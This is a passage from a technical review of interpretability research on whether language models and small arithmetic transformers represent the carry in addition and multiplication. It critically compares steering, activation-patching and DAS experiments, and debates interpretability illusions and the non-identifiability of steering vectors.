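| (4, 4, 1), correct | 1.62 | about 0.5 |
| (4, 5, 1), an error | 1.96 | about −0.1 |
| (5, 4, 2), an error | 2.00 | about 0.3 |
| (5, 5, 2), correct | 2.36 | about −0.5 |

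The two errors lie close to the boundary at 2 and flip under smaller pushes, as the carry-potential account predicts. At the final layer, though, the push needed is proportional to the gap between the two digits' scores before normalisation. The smaller thresholds therefore mean that the scores for 4 and 5 were closer together in the errors than in the correct answers. We could already infer from the error rates, which come from a much larger sample, that such small gaps occur near whole numbers.

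Activations that share a result digit provide a better argument. On a two-dimensional map of the final layer, the activations from when the model was about to produce a 1 fell into three groups, one for each value of the carry. The result digit can't explain this separation, but the column sum can. A 1 comes from a column sum ending in 1 when there is no carry, in 0 when the carry is 1, and in 9 when the carry is 2. The difference between neighbouring groups is therefore C − S, a carry change minus a column-sum change. Knowing both C + R and C − S still doesn't determine C, for the reason given in the previous section.

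The carry potential offers a way to avoid this problem, because it can differ between two activations that agree on all the whole-number quantities. Among columns with a sum ending in 3, the activations were ordered by their potential, with the errors lying between the stable groups. Appendix C of the paper confirms that this ordering is present in the original 2,560 dimensions, so the map didn't produce it. The identity for column addition can't explain the ordering, but the model's confidence might, since the model may be more likely to write a 5 when the potential is 1.95 than when it is 1.5.

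The ordering also behaved differently for sums ending in 8 and 9, where an extra carry can turn a 9 into a 0. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a continuous path between 9 and 0 in the final layer. The difference suggests that the final layer is organised mainly by the digit the model is about to write, because a direction that represented only the carry should work equally well for all sums.

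Appendix C contains no controls for the steering beyond these distance measurements and some estimates of dimensionality. It doesn't report pushes along random directions, or along a line between two groups that share a result digit. The steering test covers only sums ending in 3. The result therefore supports a narrower name than Wen and colleagues' "carry vector", such as "the direction from 4 to 5 for column sums ending in 3".

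They also offer a method for correcting mistakes as causal support for their account. One probe reads the column sum, another reads the carry potential, and a program replaces the model's digit if it doesn't fit the two readings. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3 to 89.6 per cent, so the activations contained enough information to correct some mistakes. But the program calculated the new digit itself, so the test doesn't show what the model does with that information.

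### Steering Olmo against a control

Dalton steered Olmo at layers 16 and 24 of 32, where the model still had computation to do. Each edit moved an activation's projection on the probe direction to the average for the opposite carry and changed nothing perpendicular to that direction. As a control, Dalton moved the same activations equally far along three random directions perpendicular to the probe's. The test used 73 problems in which flipping one carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. For example, dropping the carry in 48 + 35 changes the answer from 83 to 73.

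The outcome measure was the change in the log-probability of the complete flipped-carry answer relative to that of the correct answer. After the average effect of the controls was subtracted, the change was 0.004 nats (natural-log units) in the earlier version (95 per cent interval −0.003 to 0.012) and −0.002 nats in the later one (−0.009 to 0.005). A change of 0.004 nats multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 1.004. The carry direction therefore had practically the same effect as a random direction.

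This rules out a sizeable effect of these particular directions. It is weaker evidence against carry directions in general, because these directions came from the small training sets described above and because, as the comparison of probing and steering in the previous section showed, a direction can be good for reading a concept but poor for changing it. A suitable name is "incoming-carry probe direction", which identifies where the direction came from without implying that the model uses it.

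### Swapping the carry between two sums

Mueller and colleagues looked for the carry by swapping parts of activations between two sums. In one example, the model gets 17 + 25, which has a carry of 1, and 30 + 47, which has none. If part of the activation holds only the carry, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

They tried several methods for finding such a part, at every layer and at two positions, the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. In Llama, distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, with 65 per cent of swaps giving exactly the predicted answer at its best layer and 54 per cent on average. Swapping the whole activation gave 45 per cent at best. In Gemma, each method scored between 35 and 44 per cent at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues consider the Gemma results to be at chance and see only "faint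 signs of success" in Llama. DAS does not fail in general, since it reached between 91 and 100 per cent on another task in the benchmark, finding the variable for the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question.

To interpret Llama's 65 per cent, we need to know how a part of the activation that doesn't hold the carry would score. Half of the test's pairs are random. The other half are built so that the carry differs but the operands' tens digits are the same, as in 17 + 75 = 92 and 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the first sum should give 82, which is also the answer to the second sum. Copying either the tens digit of the second answer or the whole answer would therefore count as a success. In pairs built this way, the test can't distinguish the carry from the answer's tens digit.

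The random pairs can. Copying the tens digit from 77, the answer to 30 + 47, into 17 + 25 would give 72 instead of the predicted 32. For random two-digit numbers, a copied tens digit matches the prediction only about 7 per cent of the time. If all the built pairs resemble the example, some useful comparison scores follow:

- An edit that changes nothing scores 25 per cent, because half of the random pairs have equal carries and need no change.
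- Copying the whole answer scores about 50 per cent.
- Copying only the tens digit of the answer scores about 54 per cent.

The best score for swapping the whole activation, 45 per cent, is close to what copying the answer would give. This would make sense at the last token, because Llama treats a multi-digit number as one token and must have both digits ready at once. The DAS score of 65 per cent is somewhat higher than copying the tens digit alone would give, so the part it found may also contain some carry information. An average over both kinds of pair can't show whether it does, because 65 per cent could mean 100 on the built pairs and 30 on the random ones, or 65 on each. At most, this part of the activation is a candidate for the carry, with the tens digit as the main alternative. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a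 way that no set of directions can isolate.

Dalton built the pairs for DAS more strictly. The two sums in each pair had opposite carries into a chosen column but the same answer digit in the column before it. Matching that digit removes one of the confounds from the previous section, that the units digit of the answer tends to be lower when there is a carry. Flipping the carry was meant to change one digit and leave the outgoing carry the same. Dalton used 1,024 pairs for training and another 256 to choose among settings. The chosen setting was layer 7, just before the model worked on the chosen column in its written reasoning.

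On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the complete predicted answer once in the earlier version (1.6 per cent) and eight times in the later one (12.5 per cent). In the later version, the target digit changed in only nine pairs, so when the swap changed that digit, it nearly always changed it as predicted. This is only weak evidence of a real effect. The swapped part took up about half of the activation's dimensions, far too many to call a direction. The scores were also low on the pairs used for choosing settings (3 and 9 per cent), which suggests that the search never found a good solution, rather than finding one that failed on new sums.

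In the simplest test, Dalton patched whole activations, replacing the layer-27 activations of the eight tokens before the column calculation with those from a sum with the opposite carry. None of the 64 pairs gave the complete predicted answer, and the average effect on the target digit was close to zero. A complicated, nonlinear code for the carry wouldn't explain this failure on its own, because patching whole activations copies any code they contain.

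One possible explanation is that the model doesn't need to keep the carry in those eight positions. It has often written the carry down already, and later layers can look it up in the earlier text. In a separate experiment, Dalton prevented the model from attending to two written steps, the one where it used a carry and the one before it. In the fully trained version, this disrupted the answer more than blocking two random steps, although it also affected other digits.

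In an exploratory test on 15 pairs of naturally written solutions, patching had a small effect in the right direction. It raised the log-probability of the predicted digit relative to the original one by 0.21 to 0.38 nats, depending on which versions of the model supplied and received the activations. An increase of 0.3 nats raises the ratio of the two probabilities by about a third. The effects on the complete answer were smaller, and most of their intervals included zero.

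Dalton warns that these null results don't show that the network lacks a carry or doesn't use it. The model may spread the carry over more tokens or layers than the interventions covered, or represent it nonlinearly. The search may have failed for technical reasons. Or Olmo may not add in the way the idea of a carry assumes.

### A digit that changes without its carry

Other evidence suggests that a model can handle a digit separately from the carry it produces. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to the digits of one column. They then copied the activity of the neurons for the units column from one sum into another.

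In one example, the model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, and the copied activity came from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. If the units neurons passed on both the digit and its carry, the answer should become 582. If they passed on only the digit, it should become 572. Across 200 such pairs, the digit-only answers gained much more probability than the answers that included the carry. An equivalent experiment on the tens column gave the same result.

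Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. This conclusion calls for some caution because they selected the neurons using sums without carries, which would tend to miss neurons that respond to a carry. They do show that one can change a result digit in the right way without changing the carry that should go with it. A test that looks at a single digit can't detect whether the carry changed too.

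### Do the results conflict?

At first sight they do, because steering worked in Qwen and failed in Olmo. But the studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Study | Model and task | Where the intervention took place | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, three numbers, answer only | Final layer, as the digit is written | A rise in logit(5) relative to logit(4) | Outputs flipped as predicted |
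| Mueller and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, two numbers, answer only | Best layer, last token of the prompt or of the second number | The exact predicted answer | At best 65% in Llama and 44% in Gemma |
| Dalton, steering | Olmo-3-7B, two numbers, written reasoning | Layers 16 and 24, in the prompt and the reasoning | A larger shift towards the predicted answer than controls give | No difference from controls |
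| Dalton, DAS | The same | Layer 7, before the column calculation | The exact predicted answer | 1.6% and 12.5% of 64 pairs |
| Dalton, patching | The same | Layer 27, the eight tokens before the calculation | The exact predicted answer | None of 64 pairs |

Wen and colleagues' steering had to work, given where they applied it and what they measured. The same procedure would also work at Olmo's final layer, whether or not Olmo represents carries. Their result is therefore compatible with Dalton's failures, and equally compatible with Qwen having a carry direction and Olmo not having one. The benchmark results don't show which is the case either, since they concern other models and a score that the tens digit can inflate.

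Asking for the complete answer is a stricter test than comparing two logits, because it also checks that the other digits stay the same. But it can't distinguish changing the carry from changing the result digit when flipping the carry changes only that digit, as in 48 + 35. Sums with a column that adds up to 9 are a stricter test. If that column receives a carry, its digit goes from 9 to 0 and it passes a carry to the left. A model that works from right to left, as in written addition, should then change the next column too, whereas editing one digit would not by itself change the next column.

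Researchers can also steer at a point where the activation contains the carry but not yet the result digit. In Qwen, probes could barely read the column sum or the result digit before layer 24, while their accuracy for the carry rose and fell in the middle layers. In Olmo, probes at the last token of the prompt read the carry above baseline, but not the result digit. If steering there produced the predicted digit, the reason could not be that the direction already contained that digit, although an operand digit from the neighbouring column could still explain the result. Dalton's steering experiment included this position and found no effect, but it used directions learned from fewer than 200 problems. Wen and colleagues generated 10,000 problems, so the test could readily be repeated with better-trained directions.

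## What do small arithmetic models show when rival explanations are controlled?

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic provide better evidence that a network represents the carry than any large language model has so far. In networks that add, researchers have switched the carry that decides a digit and shown that other changes to the same column have no effect. In networks that multiply, a similar experiment works for some columns, but the results fit the carry alone and the column sum plus the carry equally well. The multiplication networks also seem to arrange the carry's values in a ring, which no single direction can describe.

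### Working out a carry from the left

A transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to account for a carry before it writes the digits for the columns that produce it. In 4728 + 3275 = 8003, the first digit is 8 only because the units add up to 13. The tens and hundreds columns both sum to 9, so the carry from the units passes through them and reaches the thousands.

"Carry" can mean that a column's own digits add up to 10 or more, or that the column receives a 1 from its right. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that in two-layer networks trained on three-digit sums, the first layer separated columns by whether their own digits reached 10, and the second by whether they needed a carried 1. Kruthoff then disabled the network's last block of neurons. Digits that needed no carried 1 were still right 89 to 99 per cent of the time. Digits that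 needed one were right at most 14 per cent of the time, and the rest were exactly one too low, as we would expect if the network had lost only the carried 1.

In work revised in 2026, another group of researchers trained 46 small transformers, most of them with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both. Of these, 29 were right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The accurate models that add sort each column into one of three states:

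- If the digits sum to 10 or more, a carry is definite.
- If they sum to 8 or less, a carry is impossible.
- If they sum to exactly 9, the carry is uncertain, because the column passes on a 1 only if it receives one.

To resolve an uncertain column, the network uses the state of the next column to the right, continuing rightward until it reaches one that is not uncertain. That column determines whether there is a carry. In 4728 + 3275, the hundreds and tens are uncertain but the units produce a carry, so the thousands column receives one. If the units were also uncertain, there would be no carry, because no column to their right could supply one.

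Only one random column in ten sums to 9, so long runs of these columns are very rare in random addition problems. The group's early models failed on problems with such runs until the researchers added many more of them to the training data.

### Switching only the deciding carry

Suppose we run a network on 4728 + 3275 = 8003 and replace part of its activations with the same part from a run on 4728 + 3270 = 7998. In both problems, the tens digits sum to 9 and so do the hundreds digits, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the units produce a carry. They do in the first problem but not in the second. If the copied part holds that carry, the first digit should change from 8 to 7. As a control, we copy the same part from a run on 4728 + 3274 = 8002. This problem also has a different units digit, but its units still produce a carry, so the first digit should stay 8.

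The researchers tested swaps of this kind, with same-class controls, in four models, two that only add and two that also subtract. The answers changed as the three-state account predicts. The clearest figures come from subtraction, where a column borrows a 1 from its left instead of receiving a carry from its right. In a six-digit model, three attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions) deliver the borrow. Copying all three from a problem with the opposite borrow changed the digit in 100 per cent of cases, while the controls never changed it. Copying any one head did almost nothing, so testing them one at a time would have missed their role.

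The controls show that not every change to the deciding column's digits produces the effect. On their own, they can't show whether the copied activations hold a carry or the units sum. If the activations held the sum, a later layer could compare it with 10, and both 12 and 13 would produce a carry. The outputs of the heads that compute the states are evidence against the sum explanation, because they fall into three clusters, one for each state, rather than spreading out according to the sum.

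Another rival explanation is that the head represents a result digit, which changes along with the carry when the column sum stays fixed. In one five-digit model, disabling a single head at a single token position affected the hundreds digit and every digit to its left, which are exactly the digits that a carry out of the tens column can reach. The tens and units digits were unaffected. If the head had represented one result digit, disabling it should have affected only that digit.

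Swaps can't rule out that most of the calculation happens elsewhere in the network. To test this, the researchers disrupted every node they had not linked to a step of the calculation, where a node is one head or one block of neurons at one token position. One five-digit addition model kept 94 per cent of its normal accuracy. When they left randomly chosen nodes intact instead, accuracy fell to zero.

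This test failed in a model that also subtracts. The mapped nodes chose the right sign every time but got some subtraction digits wrong. The map had left out several interchangeable heads because disabling any one of them had made little difference. Restoring about ten nodes brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94 per cent, while restoring randomly chosen nodes had little effect until there were about 80.

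The experiments give good evidence that these networks use a carry, but less complete evidence of how they compute it. They show that the carry reaches the right column and enters the digit there, but not that any particular head picks out the deciding column. The detailed tests cover only four models, and the tests of the map used one training run per model.

### Carry or borrow?

In the models that do both addition and subtraction, many nodes are used for more than one task. The researchers started one such model from the weights of an addition model. After training, it used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition model. Of those 48, 42 took part in addition, 40 in subtractions with a positive answer and 29 in subtractions with a negative one. Nodes that had added the two digits of a column typically learned to subtract them too, and nodes that had handled carries learned to handle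 borrows.

In a six-digit model, the same head computes both the carry state and the borrow state for the units, tens and hundreds, at a different token position for each column. "Carry head" is therefore too narrow a name for it, but testing it only on addition would not have shown this. For the thousands column, separate heads compute the carry and the borrow.

That doesn't mean "carry direction" is also too narrow. The network read the borrow along a similar direction in both kinds of subtraction, with an overlap of about 0.9, but this direction overlapped with the one for reading the carry by only about 0.21. In this model, a component could serve both operations while using largely separate directions. The result comes from a single model and training run.

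The researchers found no direction for the choice between adding and subtracting. When they copied the whole activation that controls this choice from an addition, the network gave the addition's digit in 96 per cent of cases, but copying any single direction from that activation never produced this result.

A name can also seem right only because the training data never separate two concepts. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny language model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In these sums, the hundreds digit of the answer is always 0 or 1 and equals the carry out of the tens. After the model had also been trained on these sums written with three digits, Shintani tested it on true three-digit sums. The model's logit for the digit that a carry flag would produce was 99 to 288 higher than its logit for the correct hundreds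 digit, depending on the type of sum.

Shintani then added training examples designed to separate the two, and the model's preference reversed, favouring the correct digit by 30 to 110 logits. An equal amount of extra training on familiar sums left the original preference in place, so the content of the new examples caused the reversal. The model still got at most 4.5 per cent of the three-digit sums completely right. The evidence consists of outputs and attention patterns, so it supports naming what the model does at the hundreds position, but not naming a direction inside the model.

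### Matching on the column sum

Carries can be much larger in multiplication. To multiply 23 by 45 in columns, we add 2 × 5 and 3 × 4 in the tens column, which gives a column sum of 22. Adding the carry of 1 from the units column (3 × 5 = 15) makes 23, so we write 3 and carry 2. With four-digit numbers, the carry into a column can be as high as 35.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate steps. The best of three models trained with a space between digits got 89 per cent of the answers completely right, while a single run without spaces reached 1 per cent. This is probably because each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also having to represent a current one. Satariyan and colleagues call this position the digit's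 prediction slot.

To test whether a slot holds the carry, they copied its activation from a source problem into a target problem with a different carry. For each target, they chose the source with the closest column sum, and the sums matched exactly in 90 to 96 per cent of cases. Suppose the target has a column sum of 47 and a carry of 10, so its digit is 7, the last digit of 57. The source has the same column sum but a carry of 5. If copying the activation transfers the carry, the target's digit should become 2, the last digit of 47 + 5 = 52.

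For the thousands column of the best model, this happened in 46 per cent of cases when the slot was patched after the third layer, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. Patching any other position after these layers had almost no effect. The last layer can still use the rest of the problem after a patch at the fifth, so the 84 per cent was not guaranteed.

Another comparison in the paper looks more impressive but is much weaker evidence. For the ten-thousands column, Satariyan and colleagues patched every layer at once. Copying the average activation of all sources with the desired carry gave the predicted digit in about 10 per cent of cases, while copying individually matched sources gave it in 85 to 95 per cent. This gap doesn't show that matching uncovered the carry, because after the last layer the slot's activation alone determines the digit. Copying one average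 into every target therefore produces the same digit every time, which is the predicted one for roughly one target in ten. Copying a matched source produces that source's own digit, which is the predicted one by design. The network would produce both results even if it had no representation of the carry, and Satariyan and colleagues call patches that include the last layer a sanity check.

Patching this column's slot only after the fifth layer succeeded just 15 per cent of the time. After the third and fourth layers, the effect appeared instead at the slot for the next digit to the left, where patching succeeded 36 to 39 per cent of the time. That column also depends on the carry, and the network seems to compute the carry there before passing it on. A direction found at the ten-thousands slot in the middle layers would therefore have little to do with how the network uses this carry.

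### Pairs that would separate the carry from the total

Matching on the column sum rules out one rival explanation but leaves two others. The slot could hold the total of 52 or just the digit 2, instead of the carry of 5, and the patch would produce the same answer.

Satariyan and colleagues also varied the size of the difference between the two carries. In the thousands column, the digit shifted by the right amount in 95 to 100 per cent of cases for every difference they tried. This rules out a signal that only marks whether there is a carry. The signal could still represent the column's total or its digit, because both also shift by that amount when the column sums match. The leftmost column has no products of its own, so its digit is the carry. Patching gave a perfect score there, but no experiment on that column alone could distinguish "carry" from "digit".

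Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs can't separate the carry from the total, and point out that pairs whose column sums differ in the last digit would. In the example above, we could use a source with a column sum of 44:

| Source | Target's digit if the slot holds only the carry | Target's digit if the slot holds the total or the digit |
|---|---|---|
| 47 + 5 = 52 (matched) | 47 + 5 = 52, so 2 | 2 |
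| 44 + 5 = 49 (unmatched) | 47 + 5 = 52, so 2 | 9 |

If copying from the second source produced a 2, this would be strong evidence that the slot holds the carry. A 9 would be harder to interpret, because the slot might hold both the carry and the column sum, and copying the whole activation would move both. The researcher would then have to copy only the part believed to hold the carry.

A network could realistically represent the total instead of the carry. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a transformer that had failed at multi-digit multiplication learned it when training also required a linear probe to predict a "running sum" from its activations. A network that keeps a running sum can get the next carry by dropping the last digit, so it may never need to represent the carry separately.

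### A ring instead of a direction

The main evidence that the activations hold the carry, and not only the total, is how they are arranged. When Satariyan and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the thousands slot after the fourth layer, the points formed a ring ordered by their carry. After the last layer, the points were no longer ordered this way and were grouped by the digit to be written. Activations that held only the total should not have been ordered so clearly by the carry, since most of the variation in the total comes from the column sum. But the map comes from one training run, and the patches replaced the entire slot, not just its position on the ring. To show that the model uses this position to produce the digit, one would have to rotate an activation around the ring without changing anything else and check that the digit changes accordingly.

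If the ring does hold the carry, "carry direction" is the wrong name. We can write an activation on a ring as:

h = m + r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

where m is the centre, r the radius, u and v two perpendicular directions, and θ an angle that depends on the carry. The projection on u alone gives the same reading for θ and −θ, just as the height of a clock hand's tip is the same at two o'clock and at ten. A fixed push doesn't work either. If the values from 0 to 30, the range in the multiplication data, were evenly spaced around a full circle, the step from 15 to 16 would point almost exactly the opposite way to the step from 0 to 1, with a cosine of about −0.99. A vector that raised the carry at one point of the ring would lower it at another.

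Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what happens when researchers ignore such a curve. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found the answers arranged around a loop in its activations. Then they moved an activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the loop or in a straight line. The model's answers passed through the days in order when the steps followed the loop. On the straight path, the answers jumped between days that are not neighbours, and for some tasks, near the middle of the path, unrelated words became more likely than any single expected answer.

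This is an objection to assuming that a single vector can set the carry to any value, but not to swapping one carry for another, since both routes end at the same point. When a network adds only two numbers, the carry is 0 or 1, and a straight line always connects two averages. "Direction" can therefore be an adequate word for the carry in addition even if it is wrong for multiplication.

### What transfers to large language models

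The experimental designs transfer directly to large models because matched sources, same-class controls and pairs with different column sums depend only on the arithmetic. The successes in small models show that such interventions can detect a carry when a network uses one, so their failures in large models are somewhat more informative.

Small arithmetic models don't make those failures conclusive. The ten-thousands column shows that a patch at the obvious position can fail because the network holds the carry at an adjacent position. Written reasoning is another complication. Satariyan and colleagues' model reached 100 per cent accuracy when they let it write out its steps, but they left this version out of their analysis because the calculation was then in the text rather than inside the network. Olmo's written steps were also in its context in most of Dalton's tests.

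The mechanisms may not transfer to large language models. The paper on the 46 models makes no claim about these larger models, which learned addition among many other things and seem to combine several methods. Kruthoff looked for the two-stage carry in three 7-billion-parameter language models and reports only suggestive evidence.

The input format also affects what a network learns. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), circular number representations reliably appear in models trained on addition when the answer spans several three-digit tokens. When the answer is a single token, whether they appear depends on the optimiser. A model that works in groups of three digits needs a carry only between groups, so it may have nothing that corresponds to a carry from the units to the tens.

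A format that helps one network may not help another. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of the numbers Olmo had to add, the fully trained version's accuracy was 56 per cent, compared with 86 per cent on ordinary sums. The two sets contained different problems, though, and the bars were only in the question, while the multiplication network had spaces in both question and answer. But the multiplication network was also trained with spaces throughout, which may be the only reason it has slots that hold its carries.

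## What does a strong effect from an intervention prove?

A strong effect proves that the change was enough to move the output at the place, on the inputs and at the strength tested. Changing these conditions can change the result. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews earlier work in which vectors obtained from differences in means lost much of their power at layers far from the one they came from, had smaller effects when prompts contained extra instructions, and made the text less fluent at high strengths.

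A strong effect from an intervention isn't enough to justify naming a direction after a concept. The network may not normally use that direction, a different direction might have worked just as well, and the intervention may have had the opposite effect on some examples even if the average effect was strong.

### Patching through an unused pathway

A patch can produce the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs a weighted sum of them:

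h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The network returns the number it receives, and this output comes entirely from h₃. The first value, h₁, is a copy of x but has no weight in the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call the second value, h₂, dormant because it has a large weight but is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which leaves h₃ out entirely:

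1. The projection on v is 5/√2 in the source run and 1/√2 in the base run, a difference of 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives the change to make, (2, −2, 0).
3. The base activation goes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, −2, 1).
4. The output becomes −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5.

Copying h₃ from the source run would have given the same output. But in this patch, h₁ supplied the difference between the two inputs, and h₂ carried it to the output. Patching either of them alone would not have changed the output. In ordinary runs h₂ is always 0, so this route from input to output exists only during the patch.

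Projecting the direction out is no more reliable as a test. Removing v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, 0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. But h₁ and h₂ contribute nothing to the network's normal output, so it would be a mistake to conclude from this drop that the network needs v.

Makelov and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this one, an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions has a larger effect than any other mixture of the two. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction with the strongest effect, so it is likely to find such a mixture unless another direction has a stronger effect.

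### The position of a name in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads and seems to play no significant part.

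They used DAS to look for a direction for the name's position in both the neurons of layer 8 and the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful patch should make the model choose John, the name in the wrong position.

Some components of a direction are inert, because the next weights multiply them by zero. The 3,072 neurons of layer 8 write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues therefore also patched each direction without its inert part. For the residual stream, they counted a component as inert if the heads that read the signal would not respond to it.

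Without a patch, the logit of the right name is about 3.3 higher than that of the wrong one. The table gives the average share of this lead that each patch removed, where more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name took the lead:

| What they patched | Share of the lead removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the layer-8 neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
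| All the layer-8 neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching all the neurons in layer 8 made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction among the same neurons removed almost half of that name's lead. Most of that effect depended on the inert part of the direction, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on a copy of the block with random weights and added the resulting change to the model's real activations, which had an even larger effect. We can't learn much about what the block computes from a direction that works this well with random weights.

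The same method that found the misleading direction also found a much better supported one in the residual stream. The effect of this direction hardly depended on its inert part, and only the heads identified in earlier work had outputs along it that changed with the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend checking more than the final output and looking in the residual stream, because it is the later layers' only source of information about what earlier layers computed at that position.

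They expect misleading directions to be common, though they don't prove it. A block of neurons between the component that writes a signal and the component that reads it will usually receive a copy of the signal, and it can write into the same channel. In a network that adds numbers, one attention head might write the carry into the residual stream at layer 2 and another might read it at layer 4. DAS could then find a direction in the layer 3 neurons where an intervention changes only the carry, but it would still be wrong to say that the network represents the carry along this direction.

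### Is "illusion" the right word?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that acceptable explanations can also fail the test. They apply it to h₃, which obviously produces the toy network's output. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of an inert part, (0, 0.4, 0.8), and an active part, (0, −0.4, 0.2). Patching only the active part from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 per cent of the intended change, so the test would classify h₃ as an illusion even though it is the correct explanation.

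The figure of 20 per cent depends on leaving the active part at its original length of 0.45. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and if we rescale the active part to that length, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, the patch gives the full 5. Neither version of the test can pick out the misleading direction v in this network. With rescaling, v also gives 5, and without it, v keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than h₃ does. The rescaled results match because the toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its activations is active, and removing the inert part of any direction leaves a multiple of that one.

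Wu and colleagues argue that an inert part is normal, because the activations that real inputs produce vary in many directions, and nothing prevents some of these from being directions that later weights multiply by zero. They also think the toy network has two legitimate descriptions, since one can write its calculation as x − x + x and treat either copy of x as the one that reaches the output. This is fair as algebra, but harder to accept as an account of what the network does, because h₂ is 0 for every input.

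On GPT-2, they regard a patch that flips 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. They warn that a large percentage change in the right name's lead over the wrong one can be unimportant. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it loses about half its lead but the answer stays the same. The leads in this experiment were much larger, though. A lead of 3.3 logits means odds of about 27 to 1, and removing 46.7 per cent of it lowers the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so patching just one will seldom flip it.

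They had also tested 40 pairs of facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, with a separate direction for each pair. Here the patches often did change the answer, for instance from Paris to Rome, and again the effect disappeared without the inert part. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was evaluated on the same pair it was trained on, so it may do nothing more general than produce the other answer.

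The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 Small, swaps succeeded about 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the neurons. Their reply addressed a 2023 version of the paper. Atticus Geiger, a developer of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the paper's 2024 version.

Wu and colleagues are right that an inert part doesn't disqualify a direction. But they don't refute the warning that a patch can succeed through a pathway the network never normally uses. It is less clear how often this happens. The toy network shows that such a patch can succeed every time, but the evidence from GPT-2 is a partial effect on new sentences and strong effects on facts also used for training. Someone who required a high success rate on new examples would have rejected the direction in layer 8, and patching the whole block would also have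 given reason to doubt it.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Even if a push works through the network's normal pathway, other pushes might have worked equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this claim. If we add a small multiple α of a vector v to an activation, then

change in logits ≈ αJv

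where J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each logit responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors share this effect. They can point in quite different directions. If v₀ is perpendicular to v and just as long, the overlap between v and v + v₀ is 0.71, and if it is twice as long, the overlap is 0.45. Outputs alone can't tell us which of these vectors matches the network's own representation.

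The proof holds for small pushes, and only if some v₀ has no effect on any of the prompts. There may be no such v₀, because a model has tens of thousands of logits but only a few thousand entries in each activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have practically no effect, but they measured how activations varied across 200 prompts, not how the logits responded. If they took one activation per prompt, the 200 activations could vary in at most 199 directions. Most of the 4,096 dimensions in their larger model would then have appeared to have no effect, whether or not the model used them. A direction without natural variation can also have a strong effect when someone pushes along it, as h₂ does in the toy network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the same ones that have little effect.

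The proof also casts less doubt on names than it might seem to. All the vectors it covers have the same active part and differ only in an inert part. If v makes a model more polite, so does v + v₀, for the same reason. There is more reason to doubt a name when two vectors have different active parts but get the same score on the one thing the researcher measures, as can happen with pushes on the carry and on the result digit.

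### Was the perpendicular vector tested alone?

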